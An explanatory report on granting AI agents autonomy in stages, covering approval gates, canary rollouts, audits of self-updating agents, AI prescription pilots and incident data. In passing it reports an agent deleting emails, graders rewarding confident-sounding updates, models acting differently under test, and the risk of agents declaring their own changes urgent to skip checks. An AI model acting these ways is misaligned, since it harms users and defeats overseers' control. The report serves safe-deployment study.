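4. Once the plan is under way, it keeps checking whether the fix has worked.

Actus assesses the risk every time because the same action can be safe at one moment and dangerous at another. Moving traffic away from a group of machines may do no harm on a quiet night but cause an outage at the region's busiest hour. An agent can therefore have an excellent record with an action and still need permission to take it.

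Downgrading could work badly in a large outage, because many systems would be behaving unusually at once and engineers might receive the most requests when they had the least time to read them. For such cases, Google has a "Red Button" that lets engineers pause all agents' actions in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 authority everywhere.

Google publishes results mainly for tools that advise engineers. In a controlled comparison, suggesting a likely cause reduced the average time to bring an incident under control by 10%. Dashboards that gather the relevant evidence reduced it by about 44% for the incidents they support. Google reports that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but doesn't give its success rate, the number of harmful fixes or how often engineers reject its proposals. It also doesn't publish how often Actus downgrades a request, or what success rate earns a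 promotion. Without these figures, outsiders can assess the design but not how safely the agent works.

Microsoft has a similar system for its Azure cloud network. Malik (2026) reports in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* that it resolved more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without help. In under 5% of cases it applied a fix when nothing needed fixing, and none of those mistakes affected customers. That last result is hard to interpret because Malik doesn't say how many mistakes there were, and 100 harmless mistakes would be much weaker evidence than 10,000.

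### Utah's AI prescriptions

In a Utah medical trial, the company Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions chosen by an AI system on 5 October 2026. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that physicians would review the system's work in three stages. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician must approve every prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes for another 400 without prior approval, and a physician reviews its decisions once a week. After that, a physician checks a sample of at least 10%. Reports differ on whether these last checks are weekly or monthly.

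The AI can choose from only eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the trial is restricted to adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes anyone who is pregnant or has a weakened immune system. Nolla must report any adverse event to the state within 24 hours.

Nolla must also meet two conditions before each reduction in oversight, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The AI's prescriptions must match the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must miss no "hard stops", which are cases where a patient doesn't qualify for the drug and the AI should refer them to a physician immediately.

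These stages are small for the conclusions they have to support. By the 3/n rule, the true error rate could still be about 3% after 100 patients without an error, and 0.6% after 500. At 0.6%, 60 of every 10,000 patients would get a wrong prescription. Nolla can also advance when physicians disagree with some of its prescriptions. If they disagree with five of the first 100, the long-run rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. Some disagreements may be harmless, since two physicians can reasonably prefer different creams.

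Missed hard stops are more serious, and the trial provides less evidence about them. Suppose five of the first 100 patients have a condition that rules out treatment, and the AI catches all five. That result is still consistent with missing up to 45% of such patients in the long run.

The final stage could also be slow to reveal a rare fault. A 10% sample has a one-in-ten chance of including any particular wrong prescription. It would take 29 wrong prescriptions for the sample to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and the physician would still have to notice the mistake.

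Nolla also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. But real patients may take worse photographs or leave out part of their medical history. Weekly check-ins with patients should reveal some mistakes that the physicians' sample misses. The remaining uncertainty may be acceptable for creams whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. It would be much harder to accept for isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, and the trial excludes it.

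Utah had already started a trial of an AI system from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes larger stages, with immediate review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. In April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board called for the trial to stop. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision. That review is a good reason to continue the first stage. But if the stage is safe because of the physicians, its safety is weak evidence that the AI can work without them.

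The physicians' assessments of the AI's recommendations are better evidence. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that they agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended in the first five months. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

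The first figure would fail Nolla's 95% threshold and the second would pass, so the people running a trial need to decide in advance whose judgement counts. Doctronic's own physicians made these assessments on a small sample, and the state has since begun an independent review.

The physicians also thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it referred to them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. More approvals might help patients, but the physicians' verdicts apply to the system before tuning.

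### Releasing a new version of an agent

An agent changes whenever somebody changes its model, instructions, tools or permissions. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* lists it as a mistake to treat new instructions as low-risk because no code has changed. It recommends recording each version in full and sending a new one only 5% to 10% of the work at first.

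If the new version does badly, operators should be able to restore a known good version within five minutes. This may not be the previous version, which might have gone live only an hour earlier. AWS recommends practising the procedure every quarter.

The mail-order company should assign each whole task to one version of the agent, because a single task involves many calls. If the old version calculates a refund and the new one pays it, staff may not be able to tell which version caused a mistake. A useful canary also takes time. If the company handles 1,000 tasks a day and gives the new version 5% of them, it needs six days to collect 300 tasks. If all 300 succeed, the company can rule out failure rates above about 1%.

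OpenAI rolls out whole models in stages. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

Some agents also change themselves, by rewriting their instructions, memory or tools in response to earlier work. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes moving each such update through four states:

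1. **Candidate.** The agent proposes an update, and the system freezes it so that it can't change during testing.
2. **Audit-passed.** The update has passed tests on new cases and met fixed requirements, such as limits on permissions.
3. **Canary.** The updated agent does a limited amount of live work.
4. **Committed.** The update becomes part of the agent's regular version.

If the candidate fails the audit or the canary, the operator keeps or restores the current version.

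To pass the audit, the candidate must be clearly better than the current version on at least one chosen goal. It must also not be much worse than a fixed reference version at any ability the operator wants to protect. If the audit compared each update only with the one before, ten updates could each lose one percentage point, for a total loss of ten.

The test cases have to be new because the agent may have designed its update around the old ones. An agent that proposes enough updates will also eventually produce a bad one that passes by luck. Lonkar therefore makes the test stricter for each new candidate. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of ever approving a bad update, the share of that risk allowed for candidate number j is

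**5% × 6 / (π² × j²)**

This gives about 3% for the first candidate, 0.8% for the second and 0.03% for the tenth. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many updates the agent proposes.

The grader can also be wrong. If it is a language model, it may give higher marks to an update that makes the agent sound more confident without improving its work. Lonkar's audit estimates the automatic grader's bias by having a more trusted method, such as a panel of people, mark a separate sample. It then subtracts that estimate, plus a margin for error, from the candidate's score.

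In a simulation with a strongly biased grader, an audit without this correction approved at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, while the corrected audit approved none. But with 5,000 test cases and 5,000 checks of the grader for each measure, the corrected audit approved only 53% to 76% of the good updates, depending on the grader's bias. With 20,000 of each, it approved nearly all of them.

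The simulation involved no real agent, and few companies could do that much checking. At 30 seconds each, 5,000 checks take about 42 hours. A company that tests less has to rely more on the canary.

Besides limiting the canary's share of the work, Lonkar suggests limiting which customers it serves, which tools and data it can use, how many calls it can make and how long it runs. For an agent that changes records, shadow mode or human approval may be safer than letting it act alone on a small scale. The agent must not update itself during the trial, because the operator would then be watching a version that had not passed the audit.

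### Why later work can differ from the trial

An agent's record covers only the kinds of task it has done. Nolla is exploring AI prescriptions for birth control, and Fadul would like to extend the acne service to patients as young as 13. Success with acne creams for adults would be little evidence that the agent can handle either. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, warning of "scope creep", in which a company makes major changes to an AI tool after it has been adopted, with less scrutiny than at the start.

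A company can reduce this problem by granting authority separately for each kind of task, as Google and Microsoft do. The mail-order company might let its agent correct spellings without approval but require a clerk to approve merging two accounts. The size of a task can also matter, as Summer Yue found when an agent that had behaved well on a small inbox deleted emails from a large one.

The supplier of the model behind an agent may also update it without any action by the company using the agent. If the supplier offers fixed versions, the company can stay on one and treat each update as a new candidate. Rerunning saved cases from the earlier trial is a quick first check, but the developers may have tuned the agent on those cases, so the company also needs new ones.

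Approval rates can mislead because people approve by habit. Microsoft's criteria for promoting an agent include how rarely people override it, but a low override rate can mean either a reliable agent or an inattentive reviewer. In Anthropic's test, people caught only about 14% of dangerous commands. If a clerk caught the same share of an agent's mistakes, an agent that was wrong 4% of the time would appear to be wrong about 0.5% of the time. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect engineers to approve by habit too if they try to review every line of AI-written code, and want them to review designs and policies instead.

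The mail-order company can measure its clerk's attention by mixing 20 deliberately wrong corrections into the agent's proposals and blocking them from taking effect. If the clerk rejects only ten of them, the agent's real error rate is probably about twice the share of its own proposals that the clerk rejects.

Removing even an attentive clerk changes the data the agent works with. During the trial, the clerk's rejections keep the agent's mistakes out of the database, so the agent never works with records it has made wrong. Without the clerk, it might delete the flat numbers of two neighbours called Smith, then a week later find two customers with the same surname and address and merge their accounts.

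A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently in a trial from how it behaves in ordinary use.

A promotion should therefore be easy to reverse. Microsoft's system automatically demotes an agent for one category of incident if its failure rate there passes a threshold, and can restrict the agent to giving advice in every category if failures rise across all of them. Suppose the mail-order company demotes its agent after three failures in any batch of 20 checked tasks. An agent that fails 2% of the time would be demoted by chance in about 0.7% of batches. If a change pushed its failure rate up to 30%, one batch would have a 96% chance of triggering the demotion.

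## What the constraints cost in speed, and how much can be recovered

Canaries, holds and trials make a company wait for evidence, and a faster agent does not shorten that wait. But some waiting produces no evidence. Amazon's *Going faster with continuous delivery* describes how the company measured, more than ten years ago, the time a change took to reach customers. Developers typically wrote the code in a day and a half, and building and installing it took less than an hour. Yet the average change went live 16 days after its developer submitted it, and for almost 14 of those days it waited for somebody to start a build, run tests or install it.

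Nobody learned anything during those 14 days. In a pilot, Amazon automated the steps, and the leading team cut the time from submission to release by 90%. Amazon reports that using one standard process also reduced defects. Bake time is harder to cut because faults need time to appear.

### Delay per change and changes per week

Suppose a change takes 1.5 days to write and 4.5 days to roll out, which is about how long a typical worldwide rollout takes at AWS. If an AI agent writes the code ten times as fast, the total falls from 6 days to 0.15 + 4.5 = 4.65 days. Even if writing the code took no time, the total would fall by only a quarter, to 4.5 days.

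The number of changes completed each week can rise much more, because a developer can start the next change while the last one is still rolling out:

| | Normal coding speed | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one change to reach everyone | 6 days | 4.65 days |
| Changes completed in a five-day week | 3.3 | 33 |
| Changes rolling out at any moment | 3 | 30 |

The tenfold rise helps a company that is adding many small, separate features, but it is little help in closing a security hole, where the delay matters and has barely changed. Work in which each step depends on the result of the last also gains little. Ten such steps would take 46.5 days instead of 60.

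### When changes overlap

Thirty changes in progress form 435 pairs (30 × 29 / 2), and any pair might interact. If the changes share machines or a database, operators can't tell from a rise in errors which change caused it.

A pipeline can keep changes apart by admitting one set at a time, but this limits how many sets get through. Suppose the slowest step takes half a working day, so ten sets can pass in a week. One developer's 33 changes would travel in sets of about three. If ten such developers work on the same system, their 333 changes would travel in sets of about 33. If 2% of changes are faulty, the chance that a set contains at least one fault is

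**1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 6%** for a set of three

**1 − 0.98^33 ≈ 49%** for a set of 33

The pipeline would then roll back about half of the large sets, and each rollback would remove about 32 good changes along with a bad one. Engineers could find a single bad change by repeatedly halving the set, but this would take up to six more canaries, or three working days.

Developers can avoid this if they work on separate services, each with its own pipeline. Some evidence comes from an AI pilot at Adidas, which the researcher Gene Kim describes in his foreword to *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a report from DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery. Teams with loosely connected systems and quick feedback became 20% to 30% more productive. Teams whose work was tied to the company's central planning software gained little or nothing. The figures are Adidas's own and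 measure code changes and features delivered, not failures.

Overlapping changes can also make rollback unsafe. At 333 changes in a 40-hour week, about 50 more go live during the six hours it might take to find a fault. Going back to the last version without the fault removes all 50. If each change has a 1-in-50 chance of being a security fix, there is a 64% chance that the rollback removes at least one such fix. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" (a pull request is a developer's proposal to change the code).

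Engineers could remove just the faulty change, provided no later change depends on it. Suppose the mail-order company starts storing flat numbers in a separate field, and a later change prints labels from that field. If engineers remove the first change alone, new labels will lack flat numbers.

Google proposes relying heavily on feature flags and other settings that can turn off faulty code immediately. Changes made after the faulty code can then stay in place. But ten on/off flags have 1,024 possible combinations, more than any team will test. Turning something off can also cause an outage, as it did at Cloudflare in December 2025.

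### How long to wait

A simple model can help a company decide how long a change should wait before it spreads. If the change waits T hours, the expected cost is

**cT + qL·e^(−λT)**

Here c is the cost of an hour's delay, q is the chance that the change is faulty, and L is the loss if a fault spreads. The hourly rate at which a fault becomes visible is λ, so if λ is 0.5, a fault takes two hours to show on average. The term e^(−λT) is the chance that a fault is still hidden after T hours.

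Waiting a little longer costs c per hour and reduces the expected loss by qLλ·e^(−λT) per hour. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

**T = ln(qLλ/c) / λ**

If qLλ is no greater than c, the best wait is zero.

Suppose q is 2%, L is $1 million and λ is 0.5. Releasing the change immediately has an expected cost of $20,000. The table shows how waiting changes that, for an ordinary change and an urgent one:

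| Wait | Expected cost if delay costs $500 an hour | Expected cost if delay costs $5,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 1.4 hours | $10,632 | $16,932 |
| 3 hours | $5,963 | $19,463 |
| 6 hours | $3,996 | $30,996 |
| 24 hours | $12,000 | $120,000 |

The best wait is about six hours for the ordinary change and 1.4 hours for the urgent one. For the ordinary change, waiting a whole day results in three times the loss of waiting six hours, because six hours without an alarm already lowers the chance of a fault from 2% to about 0.1%.

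Companies can usually only guess at L, but the formula uses its logarithm, so a guess that is ten times too high lengthens the wait by only 4.6 hours. Systematic errors are more likely in the delay cost. It should be the cost of this change arriving an hour later, without the wages of developers, who can work on something else in the meantime. Delaying a feature worth $1 million a year costs about $114 an hour, which gives a wait of about nine hours.

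If a fault takes more than 40 hours on average to show, the formula gives a best wait of zero for the ordinary change. The expected loss is still $20,000, but waiting would cost more than it saves. The company would do better to limit how many customers the change can reach, or to have somebody check a sample of results.

The model makes several assumptions that often fail:

- A hidden fault is equally likely to show in any hour. A fault in a monthly billing program shows only when the program runs.
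- A fault caught during the wait costs nothing. In practice it harms the customers in the canary, and false alarms have a cost too.
- Every hour of delay costs the same. A Christmas offer is worth nothing in January.
- The company cares only about the average loss. If losing $1 million would bankrupt it, it should wait longer.
- Holding back one change doesn't affect the others. If changes pile up behind it and go out together, the next set is more likely to contain a fault.

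### A test of checking before acting

Delay is unusually harmful when an agent repairs outages, because customers can't use the service while the agent checks its plan. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the delay from such checks in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, using a system called GuardedAct. They ran a test version of a social network, made up of 30 small programs, and gave it five kinds of fault: an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, a wrong setting and an unreliable network connection. They tested each fault 100 times.

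GuardedAct handles each fault in four steps:

1. A language model proposes repairs of five permitted types, such as restarting a program, moving traffic elsewhere or restoring earlier settings.
2. GuardedAct tries each repair in a simplified copy of the system, which replays the last five minutes of measurements and simulates the next 60 seconds.
3. It estimates the blast radius, B, from how long each nearby service would be slow or return errors, giving more weight to services with more traffic.
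4. It calculates a score and carries out repairs that score at least 0.6. It sends the rest to a person.

The score is

**1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)**

where B_max is the largest blast radius among the proposed repairs. The value r measures how easily people can reverse that type of repair, from 0.1 for a restart to 0.9 for restoring earlier settings.

| Method | Trials that recovered within five minutes | Healthy services damaged by the repair | Average recovery time | Repairs sent to a person |
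|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts directly | 64% | 25.6% | 59.6 seconds | None |
| Fixed rules | 66% | 19.8% | 60.0 seconds | None |
| The model acts directly, but only with the five types of repair | 78% | 14.2% | 52.6 seconds | None |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 seconds | 35% |

The simulation added about eight seconds per repair, but GuardedAct took only 1.8 seconds longer on average than the model acting directly, because restricting the model to five types of repair saved seven seconds. That restriction also reduced the damage by almost half. So some constraints save time, at least when an unrestricted agent would try unsuitable repairs.

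The recovery times probably understate the delay that human review would add. GuardedAct sent 35% of its repairs to a person, yet the average recovery took about a minute. Cai and colleagues don't say how long the reviewers took. If an engineer needed five minutes to answer each request, review would add an average of 105 seconds per repair, which is longer than the entire average recovery in the simulation.

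When Cai and colleagues raised the gate's required score from 0.3 to 0.9, the share of harmful outcomes fell from 12% to less than 2%. But the recovery rate fell from 94% to 65%, and people had to review 80% of the repairs.

A weakness of the score is that it can never be lower than r, so GuardedAct always goes ahead with restoring earlier settings, however much damage the simulation predicts. That could be the most dangerous repair in a system where dozens of changes have followed the faulty one. The experiment used one application and assumed that the initial diagnosis pointed to the right service, so it is early evidence for this kind of check.

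### AI, delivery speed and failed releases

Evidence from working teams is broader but harder to interpret. In June and July 2025, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. It measured throughput by how quickly and often teams released changes and how soon they recovered from failed ones. It measured instability by the share of releases that needed immediate repair and the share that were themselves unplanned repairs.

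People who used AI more reported higher throughput, whereas the 2024 survey had linked AI use with lower throughput. They also reported more instability, as in 2024. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) adds that AI use was linked more strongly with instability than with any other outcome in the survey except people's sense of their own effectiveness.

DORA tried to allow for other differences between teams. Its estimate, as quoted by RedMonk (2025), compares two people with the same traits, environment and processes, one of whom uses AI more. But a survey at one point in time can't establish that AI caused the failures. Teams under pressure to deliver may adopt AI sooner and also release changes more hastily.

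DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that speed improved before stability, since there is always pressure to move faster. In *DORA 2025*, Harvey (2025) wrote that the loss of stability often occurs where a team's foundations aren't solid. This suggests the loss might be temporary, but a later survey would have to confirm it.

DORA's 2026 report is a guide to calculating the return on AI, with no new survey of failure rates. Its sample calculation includes what it calls an "instability tax". An imaginary company goes from 50 releases a year to 56, and its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. Each failure takes four hours to repair, at $100,000 an hour:

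**50 × 5% × 4 × $100,000 = $1,000,000**

**56 × 6% × 4 × $100,000 = $1,344,000**

InfoQ (2026) reported a $344,000 increase as the downtime cost in its example of an imaginary company. About $120,000 of the increase comes from more frequent releases and the rest from a higher failure rate, which was assumed rather than measured. Cutting repair time from four hours to three would cancel almost all of the increase. The company also saves $11 million in developer time, so it has little reason to slow down. A company whose failures cause harm beyond lost hours, such as one that handles medical records, might decide differently.

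More recent data from companies that sell development tools is mixed. In its 2026 figures, Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* links AI use with a 16.2% rise in code changes completed per developer, a 242.7% rise in incidents per change, and a 441% rise in the typical time a change spent in review. If the first two figures describe the same teams, incidents per developer roughly quadrupled.

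ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports on LinearB's analysis of 2.7 million proposed changes from 253 organisations. Changes written by AI agents waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. Even in the best-performing organisations, 79% of agents' changes became part of the software within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. In weaker organisations, only 37% of agents' changes did.

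CircleCI, which sells software for testing and releasing code, found that automated tests of the main version of its customers' code passed more often during 2026, after a five-year low (Confident Commit, 2026, *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*). But most teams still weren't delivering faster, because unfinished work was piling up. This need not contradict Faros's findings, since CircleCI counts faults that tests find before release and Faros counts incidents in live systems. All three companies sell products meant to solve the problems they report.

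### Amazon's "controlled friction"

In March 2026, Amazon deliberately slowed some releases after a run of failures, including four high-severity incidents on its retail website in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document prepared for a review meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that this reference had been removed before the meeting.

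Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for Amazon's e-commerce systems, also wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. The "controlled friction" he announced was part of what NDTV called a 90-day "code safety reset", which also required engineers to document changes before releasing them.

Amazon disputes much of the coverage, including the suggestion that AI-written code was to blame. It says that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer in that incident followed bad advice an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

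The two accounts partly overlap, because an "AI-assisted change" could include one that a person wrote after taking an AI tool's advice. They differ on whether AI contributed to a pattern of incidents or only one. Limits on the scope of changes would have helped on either account. Amazon itself says that its systems let an engineer's error spread further than it should have.

The 90 days ended in June. Amazon doesn't appear to have published how many incidents it had before and after, how much the measures delayed releases, or whether it kept any of them. Even a fall in incidents would be hard to interpret, because companies usually introduce such measures after an unusually bad period, and the next few months would probably be better anyway. Fewer releases would also mean fewer failures, so the useful comparison is incidents per release.

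Amazon has not given up on speed. In November, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that a team at AWS had taken a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. The company's revised engineering guidelines put results for customers ahead of how much AI engineers use. Neither fact shows whether the reset worked.

### When waiting does more harm

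Delay is most harmful when attackers are already exploiting a security hole. If each hour of delay costs $50,000 and faults take two hours to show, the waiting-time formula gives a best wait of zero. But if a fault would crash machines within three minutes on average, the best wait is about six minutes at the same hourly cost. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 was this kind of fault. An urgent fix can therefore skip most of the bake time and still go to a small canary first.

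Outages raise a similar problem, because the rules that delay new releases can also delay the repair. Amazon therefore lets teams override both its release time windows and its alarms. An agent shouldn't be able to declare its own change urgent, because it may learn that doing so gets its work finished sooner.

Amazon warns that a team that spends too much on testing may fail because others have moved faster, but it still ranks availability first, speed second and convenience for its engineers third. A small company with few customers might reasonably put speed first, since a fault would harm fewer people and a slow start could put it out of business.

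Slow review can cause the failures it is meant to prevent. Suppose agents write ten changes a day and reviewers can check only eight. After 60 working days, 120 changes are waiting, and a new one has to wait three weeks. The reviewers will be tempted to approve changes in large groups, which are more likely to contain a fault and harder to separate when something goes wrong. DORA recommends small batches for this reason, and Amazon finds that releasing one change at a time makes faults easier to trace. To keep the backlog from growing, the company can add reviewers, automate some checks or have the agents write fewer changes.

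### Matching the wait to the risk

Some changes need a shorter wait than others. At Amazon, some teams wait minutes after a canary and others wait hours, depending on how much harm a fault could do and how long it would take to repair.

The waiting-time formula gives a rough idea of how much time a company could save by setting separate waits for different kinds of change. Suppose 10% of its changes affect payments, where a fault could cost $10 million, and the rest affect only wording, where a fault could cost $1,000. With the other values as before, the best wait is 10.6 hours for payment changes and zero for wording changes. Separate waits would bring the average to about an hour, compared with 10.6 hours if every change had to wait that long.

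This works only if the company classifies changes correctly. CrowdStrike's update was routine data, and the setting that Cloudflare changed in December controlled an internal testing tool. It is safer to classify a change by what it could affect if it went wrong, however small or routine it seems. Amazon explains how its teams choose their waits but doesn't publish a comparison with a single fixed wait.

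A team can also adjust its speed with an error budget, which is the amount of failure a service is allowed in a given period. While some of the budget remains, the team releases changes at its normal pace. When the budget runs out, the team slows down and concentrates on repairs.

Suppose a website gets 1,000 requests a minute and aims to answer 99.9% of them correctly. In 30 days it handles 43.2 million requests, so 43,200 may fail. In Google's canary example, a bad release caused 2,000 failed requests if it went to everyone at once and 100 if it went to a 5% canary first. The site could therefore have 21 bad releases a month without canaries and 432 with them, and still meet its target. If the share of bad releases stays the same, the canary lets the team release about 20 times as often for the same number of failed requests.

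Google's risk check for AI agents depends partly on the error budget. Late in a month with many errors, an agent might therefore need approval for an action it could have taken alone at the start. But a budget that counts failed requests wouldn't reflect mistakes that cause no error, such as the deleted flat numbers. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how much harm the budget check prevents or how many actions it delays.

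### Finding faults sooner

Faster detection reduces both the wait and the expected loss. For the ordinary change, where delay costs $500 an hour, the formula gives these results:

| Average time for a fault to show | Best wait | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | None | $20,000 |
| 2 hours | 6 hours | $3,996 |
| 30 minutes | 2.2 hours | $1,346 |
| 10 minutes | 55 minutes | $540 |
| 1 minute | 8 minutes | $73 |

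Companies have measured some improvements in detection, as Netflix did with its sequential tests.

Customer complaints can reveal faults that don't produce errors. Google's Detectr uses a language model to group complaints from social media, customer support and online forums into reports of possible outages. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say it has spared customers hundreds of hours of disruption in total, but they don't say how many outages this covers or how many false alarms Detectr raises. A similar tool could help the mail-order company spot a pattern in complaints about missing parcels, but only after some had gone missing.

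Google expects ordinary canaries and fixed bake times to become bottlenecks as AI increases the number of changes, which many organisations hope to quadruple. It proposes "Adaptive Progressive Rollouts", in which sensitive automatic checks assess the system's health at machine speed. Google also wants to apply them to programs that produce data, so that bad data doesn't reach the systems that use it.

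Amazon already uses a simple version of this idea. A team might wait for 3,000 successful results with no failures before continuing, which by the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. If a 5% canary receives 50 requests a minute, collecting those results takes an hour. A service with 100 times the traffic needs 36 seconds, while one with a hundredth of the traffic needs more than four days. Waiting for evidence instead of a fixed time therefore speeds up rollouts most for busy services.

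Many Amazon teams also keep a fixed wait, in case their automatic checks have missed something that a person outside the team would notice. An adaptive rollout can miss faults too, because a fault that takes a day to appear won't show up in 36 seconds, even over 3,000 requests. Google has published no measurements of how much time its proposed rollouts would save or how many faults they would let through.

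### Repairing forward

If rolling back would remove too many good later changes, engineers can leave them in place and release a correction. Google proposes having AI write and deploy such corrections automatically. This could make repairs much faster, especially when the fault is easy to locate and a test can confirm the correction.

But the correction is also a new change, written in a hurry. Suppose an AI agent writes one in two minutes, with a 10% chance of causing another fault. With the loss and detection rate from the earlier example and a delay cost of $5,000 an hour, the best wait is 4.6 hours, which would cancel most of the benefit. If the team can first turn off the faulty feature with a flag, the delay costs less and the correction can go through the normal stages.

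Google gives no success rate for automatic corrections, and its published time savings are for tools that help engineers investigate. GuardedAct's results don't supply the missing figures either, because its five types of repair didn't include writing new code.
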